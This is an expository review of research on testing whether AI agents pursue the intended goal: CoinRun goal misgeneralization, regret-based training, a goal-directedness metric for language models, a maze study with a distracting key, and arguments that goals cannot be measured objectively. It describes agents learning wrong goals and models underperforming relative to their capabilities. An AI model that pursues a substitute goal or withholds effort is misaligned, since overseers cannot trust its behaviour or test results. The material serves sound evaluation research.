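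An agent that runs to the end still picks up many coins on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that kept moving or jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. With that many levels, the 3.6-point gap is not due to chance, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent was just better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one episode, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

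"Running to the end" also fits several goals. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end passable to find out whether the agent was heading for that wall, which had always stood next to the coin, or just moving right.

| Possible goal | Coin next to the end wall | Coin moved | End wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
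| Keep moving right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs through the wall |
| What the agent did | Ran to the end | Usually ran to the end | Ran through the wall all 114 times it got there |

This counts strongly against the wall as the goal. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions. The agent also always started at the far left, so its goal could have been to get as far from its starting point as possible rather than to move right. Starting it at the right-hand end would distinguish between those two goals.

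### How many scenes have to separate the goals

More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

Later work found that a few such levels are not always enough to teach an agent the right goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a distinguishing level as one where an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the right one. In two of the paper's three grid worlds, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while in the third, 1% was enough.

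Levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one have little effect on training when they are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and these levels make up a share α of the total. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of them and nothing on the rest, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that has the wrong goal.

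If two goals call for different behaviour in only 2 of 100 test scenes, an agent with the wrong goal can still succeed in the other 98. Testers should therefore report the results from those 2 scenes separately.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the problem by selecting training levels with high regret, which is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in distinguishing levels, so it trains on them more often. In a maze where cheese usually lay in one corner, all their regret-based methods worked with 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

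This approach doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which wrong goal an agent might learn, so it is also attractive for testing. Testers could search automatically for scenes in which a capable agent does unexpectedly badly, then examine what it does in them. But the search can only find scenes that its generator can produce, and it requires a reliable estimate of the best possible score. In the most complex of the three grid worlds, poor estimates made one of the regret-based methods do worse than ordinary training.

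### Separating unwillingness from inability

An agent may also pursue the specified goal but put in less effort than it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by comparing an agent's performance with what its own capabilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀)

Here R is the agent's average score on the task, R₀ is the average score from choosing actions at random, and R* is the best average score possible with the agent's capabilities. A result of 1 means the agent made full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it did no better than random.

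In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10%, so a careful builder measures every block several times. To estimate R*, the researchers first ask the model only to find the height of a block, and they record its errors. They then simulate the towers it would build if it made errors of that size in the full task.

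Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose two models each build towers averaging 15.9 cm. The simulation predicts 16.8 cm for the first model, based on how well it measures blocks when that is its only task, so its goal-directedness is 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 0.5. The second model measures badly even then, and the simulation predicts 15.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1 because its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

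Everitt and colleagues tested eight models current in early 2025, and most scored below 1 on this task. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, which suggests that lack of effort was part of the problem, but the towers were still well below what its measuring ability allowed.

The method assumes that models try their best on the small tasks. If a model is as careless when measuring is its only job as it is during the full task, R* comes out too low and the model looks fully goal-directed. The model must also understand how the small tasks fit together, or its poor planning will look like lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach.

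A low score doesn't show that a model has no goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops after one measurement per block may be fully pursuing the goal of building a tall tower in few steps. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the goal stated in the prompt. A high score can also be misleading. A model that built tall towers whatever it was told would score 1, because the baseline is random action rather than the same model without its instruction.

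### A key that opens nothing

In February 2026, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested whether a useless object could distract an agent from its goal (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a small maze, which it saw in full as text. In one maze, it needed a key to open a door on the way. In another, the key was still there but the door was gone. A third had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them. They ran about 100 episodes in each.

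| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equal paths, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5% | Not applicable |

In the maze without a door, 75% of the agent's wasted moves took it towards the key. The agent almost always reached the goal there, so its success rate alone would not have revealed this attraction to the key. In the maze with two paths, counting wasted moves would not reveal it either, because the path with the key is as short as the other. A single run along that path fits both "reach the goal" and "get the key, then reach the goal", so the preference shows only over many runs.

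The agent took the path with the key 67.3% of the time. An agent with no preference would take each path about half the time, so the key seems to have attracted it. But Arghal and colleagues do not report how often the agent took the same path when there was no key on it. If the agent already favored that path, the key's effect is smaller than 67.3% suggests. The researchers also write that the bias lowered success, but a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance in 100 runs.

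They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in an agent that earned its reward by opening chests with keys. In training, chests outnumbered keys by two to one, so collecting every key increased the agent's reward. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

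### Looking inside the agent

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity in ordinary mazes without keys. They trained probes to recover a map of each maze from this activity, square by square. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They usually placed the goal within two steps of its true position but were much less accurate about walls.

A wrong turn may still be a sensible step towards the goal if the model is acting on a mistaken map. Arghal and colleagues therefore worked out the best moves on each recovered map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its recovered map, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze. They take this as evidence that many errors came from an imprecise map of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

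That evidence is suggestive at best. About 87% of the model's moves fit the real maze, slightly more than fit the recovered maps. Some wrong moves would be optimal on an inaccurate map by luck, and there is no chance level to compare with the 57.9%. The researchers also replaced parts of the model's internal activity to make it act as if the agent or the goal were elsewhere. Changing a single layer had no effect, and the model's moves changed only when all layers were changed at once. The model may not use these maps at all, much as the robot models represented new instructions without acting on them.

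The probes also do not remove the need for a list of possible goals. Arghal and colleagues trained them to label each square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. The key was not among the labels, so the probes' maps cannot show whether the model treated the key as a second goal.

### The argument that goals cannot be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that better tests will not solve this problem. Their example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be after some cheese. The argument runs roughly as follows:

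1. To measure whether an agent pursues a goal, someone must first state the goal and build a formal model of the agent's choices. The mouse then counts as directed towards the cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its moves.
2. Some goals predict nothing. If there is no cheese, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random fits the goal as well as any other behavior.
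3. Every goal has more finely described versions. If one goal consists of conditions p₁ to pₙ, another consists of the same conditions plus pₙ₊₁. The mouse may want any cheese, this cheese, or cheese to eat now. In general, behavior does not tell these apart unless someone defines them all precisely, which is impractical outside toy examples.
4. Other agents make the model unmanageable. When two mice compete, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially.
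5. Looking inside the agent does not help. Different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse looks for something yellow that happens to be cheese.
6. A score therefore describes how well the evaluator's model fits the agent. It does not reveal an objective property of the agent itself.

Some of these premises are stronger than others. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves call the problems in the second technical and easy to address, and testers can avoid them by using scenes where the agent's choices matter. The fourth is a serious problem for agents that compete or cooperate, but a much smaller one for a single agent in a meadow.

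To support the fifth premise, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a further classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. However, the networks sorted data points rather than acting in a world, and the classifier saw only their weights. By contrast, Arghal and colleagues recovered the approximate position of a network's goal from its activity while it was choosing moves. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that goals leave no readable trace.

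The third premise is the hardest to answer. If every test takes place in daylight, the goals "kill a pig" and "kill a pig in daylight" lead to the same behaviour. A test at night can distinguish them, but someone can always add another condition that the testers have not varied.

### Ruling out named rivals

A test can still be useful without singling out one goal. It can compare the specified goal with particular rivals and rule some of them out, as the test with the passable wall ruled out "reach the end wall".

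One scene can provide evidence against many narrower goals at once. Suppose ten conditions, such as daylight, grass and a full-grown pig, have held in every test so far. Adding one or more of them to "kill a pig" gives 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, narrower goals. The testers then build a scene where none of the ten holds. An agent with any of the narrower goals has no reason to kill the pig there. If the agent kills it as reliably as before when told to, and leaves it alone when told to collect wood, that is evidence against all 1,023.

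A failure in that scene would be much harder to interpret, because the agent may just see badly in the dark. A success would still fit some other goals, such as "kill pigs by day on grass or by night on snow" and any goal that depends on a condition the testers never changed.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make a similar distinction for predicting what an agent will do in a new setting. They call an agent weakly predictable if its past behaviour rules out at least one of its options in that setting, and strongly predictable if it rules out all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the option it rules out is the dangerous one.

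Sometimes an agent's past behaviour doesn't show what it will do in a new situation. In one example, a medical system knows exactly how two treatments affect its patients, but then has to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything the system has done so far. One favours the first treatment and the other favours the second, so an observer can't rule out either treatment. This observer knows what the system is trying to maximize and is unsure only about its beliefs. Testers who are also unsure about an agent's goal can rule out less.

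Bellot and colleagues show that ruling out an option tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the observed behaviour. For a Minecraft agent that will hunt at night, a few hundred night-time episodes are therefore more useful than the same number in daylight.

Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this, since they agree that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if evaluators state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. For a test of instruction following, the most important assumption to state is which other goals the test could have detected.
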